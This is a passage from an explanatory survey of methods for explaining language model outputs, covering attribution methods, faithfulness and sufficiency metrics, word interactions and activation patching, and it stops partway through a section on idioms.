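# Explaining language models when meaning depends on context and culture

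## Token-level explanations, ambiguity and stability

A language model takes in text and produces a label, a probability or more text. It does this using millions or billions of learned numbers, and inspecting those numbers does not show why a particular text led to a particular output. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods. These most often produce a token-level explanation, which scores each token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) by how much it contributed to the output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with stronger colour on higher-scoring words. A procedure that computes such scores is called an attribution method.

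When a model labels a film review positive, a token-level heat map might mainly highlight the word "gorgeous". For a plain sentence, that may be close to a complete explanation. Heat maps are much harder to interpret when a word has two meanings, or when a sentence means different things to different communities. The highlighting can also change when someone rewords the text slightly or switches to another attribution method.

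### From text to internal activity

Before the model computes anything, a tokenizer divides the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while rare ones are split into pieces. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that the tokenizer determines the units of language used in every later step, including the units that can receive a score.

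Each token then gets a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the word "bank" has the same vector in every sentence, apart from a marker for its position. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention adds a weighted mixture of other tokens' vectors to each token's vector. After a few layers, the vector for "bank" contains information from "boat" and "drifted" in "the boat drifted towards the bank", and from "loan" in "the loan came from the bank". These context-dependent vectors are the model's internal activity.

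The context a token can draw on depends on the type of model. *Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) compares BERT, which classifies or fills in text, with GPT-2, which generates text one token at a time. A token in BERT can draw on words on both sides, while a token in GPT-2 can draw only on the words before it. In GPT-2 the activity at "bank" is identical in "The bank was steep" and "The bank was closed", and the model can distinguish the two senses only at "steep" and "closed". Chatbots mostly work like GPT-2, so they may settle a word's sense some distance after the word.

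The vectors are hard to interpret because a single neuron (one number in the list) often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to separate these concepts. It learns to represent the model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a very large set, and then to rebuild the original activity from those few. Each item, called an internal feature, is a direction in the activity that ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Anthropic extracted millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and that amplifying this feature changed the model's output in predictable ways. They also report critics' findings that features can fail to detect the concept on their label, and that steering a model through features works less well than prompting it.

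### How attribution methods get their scores

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters is to delete it and run the model again. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing, and runs the model on each one. It then fits a linear formula that gives each word a coefficient, so that the coefficients of the words left in a copy add up to roughly the model's output for that copy. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The coefficients are the scores, and the user limits how many words can have one.

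In their best-known example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts it had not trained on. LIME put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. LIME's weakness is its linear formula. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the text being explained, there may be no faithful linear formula.

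*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives deletion a stricter basis. It starts from the model's average output when no words are given, adds the words one at a time, and records how much each one changes the output. A word's score is the average change it makes over every possible order, which game theorists call the Shapley value. The scores and the starting value add up exactly to the output. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of additive scores can do this while also giving absent words zero and never lowering a word's score when a change to the model raises that word's contribution or leaves it the same.

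Testing every subset of words takes a lot of computation. A sentence of 20 words has more than a million subsets, so in practice software samples them. Most models also cannot run on text with missing words, so something has to replace each word that is removed. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, list zeros, averages and samples from a distribution as candidates, and find no clear way to choose among them.

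Gradient methods leave the words in place and use calculus. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input number changes slightly. Used on its own it can miss the obvious, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed with a toy network whose output rises in step with its input until both reach 1 and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit, although moving it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, collects the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ to the actual input x:

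scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the model's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the toy network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest using an all-zero vector as the baseline. The points between that vector and a word's vector generally don't correspond to any word, which Zhao and colleagues list as a drawback of the method.

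Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the other end. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised it for images, and others soon carried it over to text. The method takes the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, and each neuron divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed on the way forward. Suppose a neuron holds a relevance of 2, and one input supplied 3 units of its activity and another supplied 1. The inputs receive 1.5 and 0.5. In symbols, for neurons i feeding neurons j,

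Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where z is a neuron's activity, w the weight of a connection and R the relevance. The total stays constant from layer to layer, except for what the network's built-in offsets absorb.

Attention complicates this because it multiplies two things that the model has computed: the weights, which determine where to draw from, and the content drawn. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of handling this. An older rule treats the weights as constants and assigns all the relevance to the content, while a newer variant, AttnLRP, assigns half to each. When a context word helps to resolve an ambiguous word by redirecting attention, the older rule therefore assigns it no relevance for that effect.

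Each attribution method measures something slightly different. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace the differences to five choices, including what it means for a word to be absent and what the input should be compared with. They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simple example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output to the first input, while Shapley averaging credits half to each, and both results are valid. Methods also often rank the words behind the same prediction differently on real texts.

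### Kinds of ambiguity

A text is ambiguous when it has more than one reading. The simplest source of ambiguity is a word with more than one sense. In "she picked up the bat", the bat may be an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Grammar can also make a text ambiguous, even when none of its words are. In "Anna watched the man with binoculars", either Anna or the man may have the binoculars.

A figurative phrase can also be read literally, so "he threw in the towel" may describe a man giving up or a man doing laundry. Irony reverses a sentence's meaning without changing its words. "Great, another delay" is a complaint from most travellers but a sincere remark from someone who has arrived late for the train. Cultural context is the shared knowledge, norms and usage that determine what a text means within a community. "She wore white to the funeral" describes ordinary mourning dress in parts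 of Asia but a breach of manners in much of Europe.

Some of these cases are harder to explain with a heat map than others. The sense of "bat" usually depends on a neighbouring word, which can receive a high score. The binoculars sentence has no such word, because its two readings differ only in how the same tokens fit together. The towel idiom means "gave up" only as a whole. With irony and the funeral, part of the evidence lies outside the text, in the situation or in the reader. Even when a heat map highlights sensible words, it doesn't show which reading the model used. A high score on "bat" looks the same whether the model processed the word as an animal or as a club.

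### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what drove the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against conflating the two. In their example, a judge receives a prediction about whether an offender will reoffend, along with an explanation. The worst outcome may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misdescribes the model.

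Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People using it would make better decisions because the sensible-looking maps would accompany the correct answers, but the maps would still show nothing true about how the model works. For this reason, Jacovi and Goldberg don't want tests of faithfulness to involve any human judgement.

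There is evidence that the explanations people agree with most are not always the most faithful to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support each label, known as rationales. It compared token scores from attention weights, plain gradients and LIME. Attention weights agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but on six of the seven, removing the tokens that LIME picked out changed the output most. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested for a link directly, using about 400 sentence pairs for each of three models, and found correlations between human agreement and faithfulness smaller than 0.04. A sample of that size could easily miss a weak correlation, but a strong one looks unlikely.

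### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Since nobody can look up what truly drove an output, researchers test faithfulness by erasing words. They first turn the scores into a set of cited tokens, for instance by taking the highest-scoring ones. DeYoung and colleagues take as many tokens as people marked on average in the dataset concerned. Let p be the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Then:

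comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the cited tokens)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(cited tokens alone)

If the model relied on the cited tokens, removing them should greatly reduce its confidence in its prediction, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those tokens should reduce its confidence only slightly, so a good explanation has low sufficiency under this definition, although the name suggests that higher is better.

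An example from Basu and Chakraborty shows how confusing this becomes. A model labels "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" positive with a probability of 0.78. An explanation cites "gorgeous" and "seductive", which alone give a probability of 0.72. With no text, the probability is 0.50. Suppose also that deleting the two words from the sentence lowers the probability to 0.60.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Better when |
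|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.78 − 0.60 | 0.18 | high |
| Sufficiency as a drop in probability | 0.78 − 0.72 | 0.06 | low |
| Sufficiency reversed | 1 − (0.78 − 0.72) | 0.94 | high |
| Share of the prediction retained | (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) | 0.79 | high |

The last three rows all measure whether the cited words are enough, but they differ on whether a higher or lower score is better. DeYoung and colleagues use the plain drop, where lower is better. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed it so that a higher number would mean a more faithful explanation, but kept the name. Basu and Chakraborty use the retained share, also with higher as better. The split remains, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define sufficiency as the drop,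 with lower as better. Anyone comparing figures across papers has to check the formula first, because a sufficiency of 0.06 is excellent under one definition and very poor under another.

The retained share is needed because a model may favour one answer before it has any text. Carton and colleagues describe a detector of personal attacks that predicts "no attack" for an empty input. For a harmless comment in which annotators had marked no words, the empty set scored 0.971 for sufficiency on their reversed scale. Measuring against the empty input corrects for this.

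Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also conflict. One comment from the same dataset contained two personal attacks, and the annotator marked only one. On the reversed scale, the annotation's sufficiency was a perfect 1.0, but its comprehensiveness was 0.001 because the other attack still triggered the detector. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for some model and input, the two measures will rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in the term "faithfulness" and recommend that auditors justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

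Deleting tokens can also leave unnatural text such as "Gorgeous seductive", and a model may falter on it simply because it is odd. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeated the test with the missing words replaced by words from other texts. In the film example, the retained share fell from 0.79 to 0.39. They also compared each explanation with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and counted how often it did better. When Llama 3.2 judged whether one sentence follows from another, attention weights beat the random sets 86.4% of the time under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. This was the widest gap. In 23 of 28 such comparisons, the choice between deletion and replacement did not change whether the result met their threshold for positive evidence. More worrying, the explanation did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 English set-ups with deletion. A raw comprehensiveness or sufficiency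 score is therefore weak evidence without a comparison to random tokens.

### Stability and context sensitivity

A stable explanation changes little when the text or the set-up changes in ways that should not matter, such as replacing a word with a synonym, reordering clauses, or training the same model again from a different random start. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) describes two standard measures for numerical inputs, Max-Sensitivity and Average-Sensitivity, which take the largest and the average change in the scores when the input shifts slightly. These measures suit text poorly, as Jacovi and Goldberg observe, because words are discrete. A word such as "bank" cannot be shifted slightly in the way that a photograph can be made one per cent brighter.

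A chatbot usually picks its next token partly at random, so a second run may produce a different token, and Amara and colleagues note that the whole explanation can change with it. This change doesn't show that the attribution method is unstable, because the output being explained is different. A fair test of stability keeps the explained token fixed.

An explanation should also be sensitive to context, meaning that it should change when the context changes what the text means to the model. Amara and colleagues propose testing this with pairs of sentences that differ in one decisive word. Their example is "My grandmother is a loving individual, however she also tends to be", with "strict" replacing "loving" in the second version. The model should continue the two differently, and the explanation should give the swapped word a high score in both. Pairs in which the replacement is close in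 meaning should yield similar explanations.

Jacovi and Goldberg identified an assumption behind much of the field's testing, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that explanations should be similar for similar decisions and different for dissimilar ones. A method can easily pass a test for either property alone without explaining the model's reasoning. One that always highlights the first word of the text is perfectly stable, and one that highlights words at random will change its explanation whenever the context changes. An explanation should change when, and only when, a change to the input affects the model's processing.

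It is hard to tell which edits to a text should leave its explanation unchanged. The output is an unreliable guide, because a model may label both "The bank staff were lovely" and "The bank was lovely for a picnic" as positive, even though "bank" has a different sense in each. Human judgment of what matters is also unreliable. To a person, replacing "Posting" with "Message" at the top of a newsgroup post changes nothing of substance. But the edit would remove one of the main pieces of evidence used by Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier, so an explanation that didn't change would be wrong.

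## What one score per word leaves out

SHAP's averaging over word orders throws away information about how the words combine. Two words are enough to show what goes missing.

### A two-word example

Call the words A and B, and let v be the model's output when it receives only the words in brackets. If A arrives first, it moves the output from v(∅), the output with neither word, to v(A). If A arrives second, it moves the output from v(B) to v(A, B). Each order counts for half:

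score(A) = ½ × [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v(A, B) − v(B)]

For a text of n words, the average runs over every subset of the other words. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) give a subset of t words the weight 1 / (n × C(n−1, t)), where C(n−1, t) is the number of subsets of that size. When n = 2, the empty subset and the subset containing the other word each have a weight of one half.

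Now take "That beat is sick", said in praise of a piece of music. Suppose that a sentiment model scores the text 0 when both "beat" and "sick" are missing, −0.6 with "sick" alone, +0.1 with "beat" alone and +0.7 with both. The other two words stay in place throughout, and the numbers are invented for illustration. Then:

score("sick") = ½ × (−0.6 − 0) + ½ × (0.7 − 0.1) = −0.3 + 0.3 = 0

score("beat") = ½ × (0.1 − 0) + ½ × (0.7 − (−0.6)) = 0.05 + 0.65 = 0.7

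A heat map of these scores would colour "beat" strongly and leave "sick" blank, even though "sick" expresses the praise and deleting it would cut the output from 0.7 to 0.1. "Sick" scores zero because the score averages two large effects that cancel. Adding "sick" alone lowers the output by 0.6, and adding it to "beat" raises the output by 0.6.

The missing quantity is the interaction, the part of the output that depends on the two words jointly:

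interaction = v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 0.7 − 0.1 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2

The output of 0.7 is the sum of +0.1 for "beat", −0.6 for "sick" and +1.2 for the pair. Shapley averaging gives each word half of the interaction, so "beat" gets 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and "sick" gets −0.6 + 0.6 = 0. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) gives the general formula for rebuilding ordinary Shapley values from interaction scores. This can't be done in reverse, because nobody can work out from 0.7 and 0 how much of each score came from the pair.

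### Different models with the same scores

Three imaginary models all output 1 for a text containing words A and B, and 0 for a text containing neither.

| Model | A alone | B alone | Both | Score of A | Score of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds two independent cues | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Needs both words together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Needs either word | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

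The first model's input might be "funny and touching", where each adjective adds something. The second's might be an idiom that means nothing until it is complete, and the third's a complaint that uses both "awful" and "terrible". The heat maps are identical, but deleting B halves the first model's output, reduces the second's to zero and leaves the third's unchanged.

Two models give a pair of words the same scores exactly when they have the same v(A, B) − v(∅), which is the sum of the scores, and the same v(A) − v(B), which is their difference. Adding the same amount to both single-word outputs therefore changes neither score. In the music example, adding 0.6 to each gives a model whose output is 0 for "sick" alone, 0.7 for "beat" alone and 0.7 for both. This model ignores "sick" and raises its output whenever "beat" is present, but its heat map is the same as that of the model that interprets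 the slang correctly.

As the number of words grows, one score per word quickly leaves out more of a model's behaviour, because the model can respond differently to every subset of the words. *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (Jumelet and Zuidema, 2023) makes the same criticism in general terms, noting that a reader cannot tell whether a large score comes from the word alone or from its combination with neighbouring words.

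### Interaction scores

The obvious remedy is to report interactions between words as well. Sarpong and Commey explain that the Shapley-Taylor index extends Shapley values from single words to groups, and equals the ordinary values when groups are limited to one word. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) applied the index to language models and found larger interactions between words within idiomatic expressions. This is the pattern one would hope for, but it doesn't show how the model processes the idiom internally.

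Negation gives a similar result. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods with one score per word give positive scores to "never" and "fails", as if each were positive on its own. Their method, SPEX, gives a joint effect for the pair.

Scoring groups of words can take too much computation because the number of groups grows quickly with the length of the text. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and about 75 million groups of five. Older interaction methods go through all of these groups, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of those methods at around 20 words. SPEX can handle about 1,000 words by assuming that only a few groups matter. It deletes words in patterns borrowed from error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy lines. A decoder treats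 the changes in the model's output as the received signal and works out which groups of words had an effect. The method can fail if many groups matter at once.

Kang and colleagues judge an explanation by how well it predicts the model's output on texts with random words missing. They measure this with R², where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The music example shows why this test favours interactions. Adding up the Shapley values predicts 0 for "sick" alone and 0.7 for "beat" alone, both wrong by 0.6, and R² across the four versions of the text is only 0.15. The best formula with one number per word reaches 0.58, and adding the interaction raises that to 1. In experiments on film reviews and two sets of questions about long passages, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than methods without interactions.

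Measuring the joint effects of words can also reveal influences that a heat map would miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the runaway trolley is heading away from the five people and pulling the lever may strain a muscle. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the famous version of the problem.

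SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find five-word interactions among 100 words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts this roughly tenfold. It uses the fact that when a large group of words has a strong effect, its smaller subgroups usually have one too. In the paper's samples, this held for more than 80% of the subgroups checked. Decision trees learn such nested patterns easily, so ProxySPEX runs the model on a limited number of masked texts, fits trees to the results and reads the interactions off the trees. The total time falls by less than the number of runs, about three times for a small sentiment model and five times for a larger image-and-text model. The method does worse when interactions aren't nested.

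Thies and colleagues report that ProxySHAP, a newer method of this type, has lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets. It adds a correction for the difference between the trees and the real model, but the correction's random error can grow steeply with group size. They recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts, so on longer texts the user generally has to rely on the trees alone.

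More efficient computation doesn't determine which interaction score to use. *Faith-Shap* (2022) compares several on a review whose writer was "completely blown away". The pair "blown, away" scores 0.293 under the paper's own index, 0.345 under Shapley-Taylor and 0.318 under an older Shapley index. These scores are close, but the methods rank words and pairs differently. The paper's own index puts the single word "remember" above the pair, while Shapley-Taylor puts the pair first and "the, first" second. Integrated Hessians, a gradient-based method, ranks pairs involving the full stop highest.

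Jumelet and Zuidema tested the choice more strictly. They trained small networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages with known grammar rules, then checked whether interaction methods found the symbols that the rules connect. Some methods succeeded, but only in certain configurations, including what replaced a removed symbol. Success on the artificial languages also didn't reliably carry over to a large model trained on English.

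The results may also be hard for people to read. ProxySPEX needs about 200 terms to reproduce a model's behaviour well on one text, and Butler and colleagues admit that interactions are harder to take in than single scores. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) criticises one piece of evidence that SPEX matches human understanding. Kang and colleagues compared its interactions with the passages that people marked as necessary to answer a question. Those marks do not show how the passages fit together, so agreement with them is weak support for the combinations that SPEX reports.

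### Phrases and sentences

A simpler remedy is to score larger pieces of text. Attribution methods that work by deleting text can remove a phrase or sentence as easily as a word, and readers find a whole phrase easier to interpret than scattered highlights.

Attribution methods can also agree more about which phrases matter than about which tokens do. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, applied six methods to a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They compared the most important tokens under each pair of methods, then the phrases containing those tokens. On their scale, 0.5 means that two methods share nothing and 1 means that they agree completely. Average agreement was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Some increase is inevitable, because two methods can pick different words in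 the same phrase. But random selections scored 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases, so the margin over chance grew from 0.07 to 0.12.

Part of the disagreement arises because each method tends to favor certain kinds of words. Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that both of the methods they compared had picked out. Plain gradients chose the noun in 99% of them. In about half of those cases, a variant that multiplies the gradient by the input chose "the" instead. The two methods often disagreed about the word even when they agreed on the phrase.

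However, two of the six methods, Integrated Gradients and the gradient-times-input variant, agreed with the other methods no more than with a shuffled copy of their own scores. Changing the cut-off for which tokens count as important fixed this, so the result depends heavily on the cut-off. Kamp and colleagues also warn that on other tasks, the choice of word within a phrase may matter a great deal. A single score for "a sick beat" would hide the contribution of "sick", the word whose sense is in question.

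Sentence scores vary less between runs than token scores do. SHAP samples subsets of the text at random, so rerunning it on the same text and model can give different scores. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) ran SHAP ten times per text on three datasets and four models, and measured how much the top-scoring quarter overlapped between runs. The overlap was higher for sentences than for tokens in all 12 combinations of dataset and model, with a typical gap of 12 to 67 percentage points.

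Much of this may come from the number of possible subsets. A text of 11 sentences has only 2,048, which is within the number of runs that Zafar and colleagues allowed, so random sampling has little effect on the scores. The same text might have 200 tokens, which give far too many subsets to run. The advantage often disappeared when they computed token scores first and added them up by sentence, which fits this explanation.

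Zafar and colleagues also compared models trained twice from different random starts. The explanations were more consistent for sentences than for tokens in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, but on Wikipedia articles they were more consistent for tokens with all four models. In the best case for sentences, a BERT model on film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for 53% of the texts, while the top quarter of tokens never was. But a perfect match is much more likely with short lists. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two randomly chosen pairs would match one time in 28.

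It is less clear whether sentence highlights help people. Zafar and colleagues asked paid workers to label texts with no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. On film reviews, both kinds of highlight lowered accuracy, from 87% without highlights to 80% with tokens and 84% with sentences. The difference between tokens and sentences was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On the harder Wikipedia task, workers were fastest with sentences. Accuracy there was 62% without highlights, 61% with tokens and 65% with sentences, but these differences were not statistically significant.

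Giving a larger unit one score hides how the words inside it interact. Scored as a single piece, "That beat is sick" correctly gets 0.7, which avoids the misleading zero on "sick". But the reader still can't tell whether the model used the slang meaning of "sick" or just responded to "beat". The three models in the table above also can't be told apart, since each would give 1 to a phrase containing both words. Interactions between units remain hidden too.

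### Choosing the units

Scoring units of text requires deciding where each one begins and ends. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents MExGen, a system that uses software to make these divisions. MExGen first scores the largest units, such as paragraphs or sentences, and then divides only the highest-scoring ones into phrases and words. This keeps the number of model runs roughly proportional to the number of units. In their tests on summaries and question answering, MExGen's explanations were more faithful than the alternatives, including models' explanations of their own answers.

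The search never reaches an important word in a paragraph with a low overall score. The same kind of cancelling happens with whole words in the music example. One of MExGen's three scoring rules also removes one unit at a time and records the drop. Applied to "That beat is sick", it would give "beat" 1.3 and "sick" 0.6. This gives "sick" credit, but the scores add up to 1.9 for an output of 0.7 because the rule counts the interaction twice.

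MExGen explains whole passages of generated text, which adds another choice. A deletion method needs a number to track, so the user must choose a measure of how much a new answer differs from the original. If the model's probabilities are available, this can be the average log probability of the original words. Otherwise, it is a measure of how similar the two texts are. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that several of these measures gave similar explanations in automated tests, but people judged some of them to be more faithful than others.

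CafGa (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose how to group words for scoring. In one example, a model decides whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who loves beef but won't eat it raw. Scores by sentence pointed to the two relevant sentences. The user then separated out phrases such as "signature and only dish", and the new scores showed that these phrases had led the model not to recommend the restaurant. CafGa also measures fidelity by adding or deleting the highest-scoring groups first and recording how quickly the output changes. By this measure, fidelity rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

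In the user study, ten people, six of them with machine-learning experience, made explanations with CafGa. The experienced users rated it 5.0 out of 7 for ease of use and the others 3.0, although both groups found it helpful for understanding the model. Four experts then compared these explanations with automatic ones for the same texts and chose the most helpful. They preferred the explanations with human-made units 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and those of PartitionSHAP, an automatic version of SHAP for groups of tokens, 8%. The sample is small, and because the study measures how useful people found the explanations, it mainly tests plausibility. The fidelity score guards against explanations that merely please the user, but a user who keeps moving the boundaries until the result looks sensible can still be misled.

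### Asking why one output and not another

Contrastive explanations keep the tokens and change the question. Ordinary scores for a generated word mix together everything that made it likely, including its grammar, its topic and its tone. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, ask instead why the model chose one word over a particular alternative. With q for the model's output for a word, the deletion version is:

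contrastive score = [q(chosen, full text) − q(chosen, token deleted)] − [q(alternative, full text) − q(alternative, token deleted)]

In their example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores tend to single out "from", which only calls for a verb ending in "-ing". Deleting "from" makes "crying" less likely by about as much as "barking", so its effect largely cancels when the two are compared. "Dog" then stands out as the reason GPT-2 prefers "barking" to "crying", and "stop" as the reason it prefers "barking" to "walking".

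Contrastive explanation is useful for ambiguity when each reading has its own output. A translator from English to German must render "bank" as "Ufer" for a river and "Bank" for money, so contrasting the two words is a direct way to ask what settled the sense. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) applies a similar method to speech translation. In its example, a speaker says "I was curious" and the system translates "curious" with the feminine "curiosa". The contrastive maps mark the parts of the recording that favoured this form over the masculine one.

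Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself". In this pair, we know in advance that the evidence is "teenagers". Contrastive scores generally ranked the evidence higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores sometimes did no better than random numbers.

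The benefit to people was smaller. Ten graduate students gave 4,000 answers about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based explanation and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had made a mistake, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, with or without an explanation.

Contrast takes little compute, since a single run of the model gives its output for every possible next word. But the choice of the alternative is arbitrary, and each one produces a different map. The two outputs can also be compared in more than one way, and *The Unheard Alternative* shows separate maps for a difference and for a relative measure. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that a score has no meaning until someone states the question. When a chatbot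 is halfway through an answer, its own earlier words are part of the input and may deserve high scores for the next word, but those scores don't show which part of the user's request led to the answer.

Often there is no suitable alternative token to compare. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected 926 failures of small open models on tests of instruction following, mathematics, coding and multi-step tasks. To use a failure, they had to find the first wrong token, a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path, and a clear preference by the model for the wrong token. Only 17% to 41% of the failures qualified, depending on the test.

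Among those that did, the heat map alone revealed the problem in most cases outside mathematics. For example, when a model used a comma after being told not to, the map showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against using one. Many mathematical errors stayed unexplained, even after Tan and colleagues traced the scores through the layers. A contrast still gives only one number per token, so it has the same problem of hidden interactions. For errors that build up over several steps, Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or steps of reasoning.

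## How a model holds two readings of one text

Contrastive explanations address ambiguity by comparing a model's outputs, so they don't show whether its internal activity supported one reading or several along the way. Researchers with access to that activity can test this more directly. They keep the text the same, change the activity at one place in the network, and see how the output changes.

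### Knockout and activation patching

Each layer of a language model has two main parts. Attention uses several parallel units called heads, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately.

In a knockout, the researcher replaces the activity of one part of the model with zeros, or with its average over many texts. Using the average removes what is specific to this text but keeps the activity at an ordinary size. If the probability of an output then falls, that part was contributing to it.

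In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on one text and saves its activity, then runs it on a second text and replaces some of the activity with the saved version (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose a model tends to continue "He sat on the river bank and" with "fished", and "He walked into the savings bank and" with "queued". If copying the activity at "bank" from the first run into the second makes "fished" more likely, then that activity carried information about the river.

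One such experiment is weak evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls for evidence that patching restores a behaviour, that knocking out the same part destroys it, and that both effects carry over to new examples. The inserted activity may also be unlike anything the network normally computes, just as deleting words can leave unnatural text. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews other problems. A patch can work through a normally dormant route, and later layers can compensate for a knockout and hide its effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that results also depend on how the researcher measures the output and constructs the second text.

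### Idioms

"Kick the bucket" can mean to die or to strike a pail with one's foot. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines 245 English idioms whose literal meaning people had rated as plausible, mainly using Llama3.2-1B, a small model with about a billion learned numbers. The researchers put each idiom into a template that leaves both readings open, such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word the model predicts indicates which reading the prediction favours, since "old" or "sick" suggests a death and "angry" or "mad" suggests a kick.

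To collect such words, Oh and colleagues had a larger model write a figurative and a literal paraphrase of each sentence, such as "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". They then compared the larger model's scores for every possible next word after each paraphrase. The 20 words whose scores rose most after the figurative paraphrase, relative to the literal one, became the figurative set, and the 20 that rose most after the literal paraphrase became the literal set. The figurative score F is the total probability that the model under study gives to the figurative set, and the literal score L is the total it gives to the literal set.

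Knockouts at the idiom's own tokens had large effects in layers 0 to 3 and very little effect from layer 4 onwards. Replacing the output of attention in layer 1 with its average lowered F by 0.30 and raised L by 0.16. Knocking out the early MLPs also lowered F and raised L. The early layers therefore seem to build the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. In layer 1, the same knockouts did much less damage to the paraphrases, which suggests that this layer does something specific to idioms. Layer 0 mattered for every kind of sentence.

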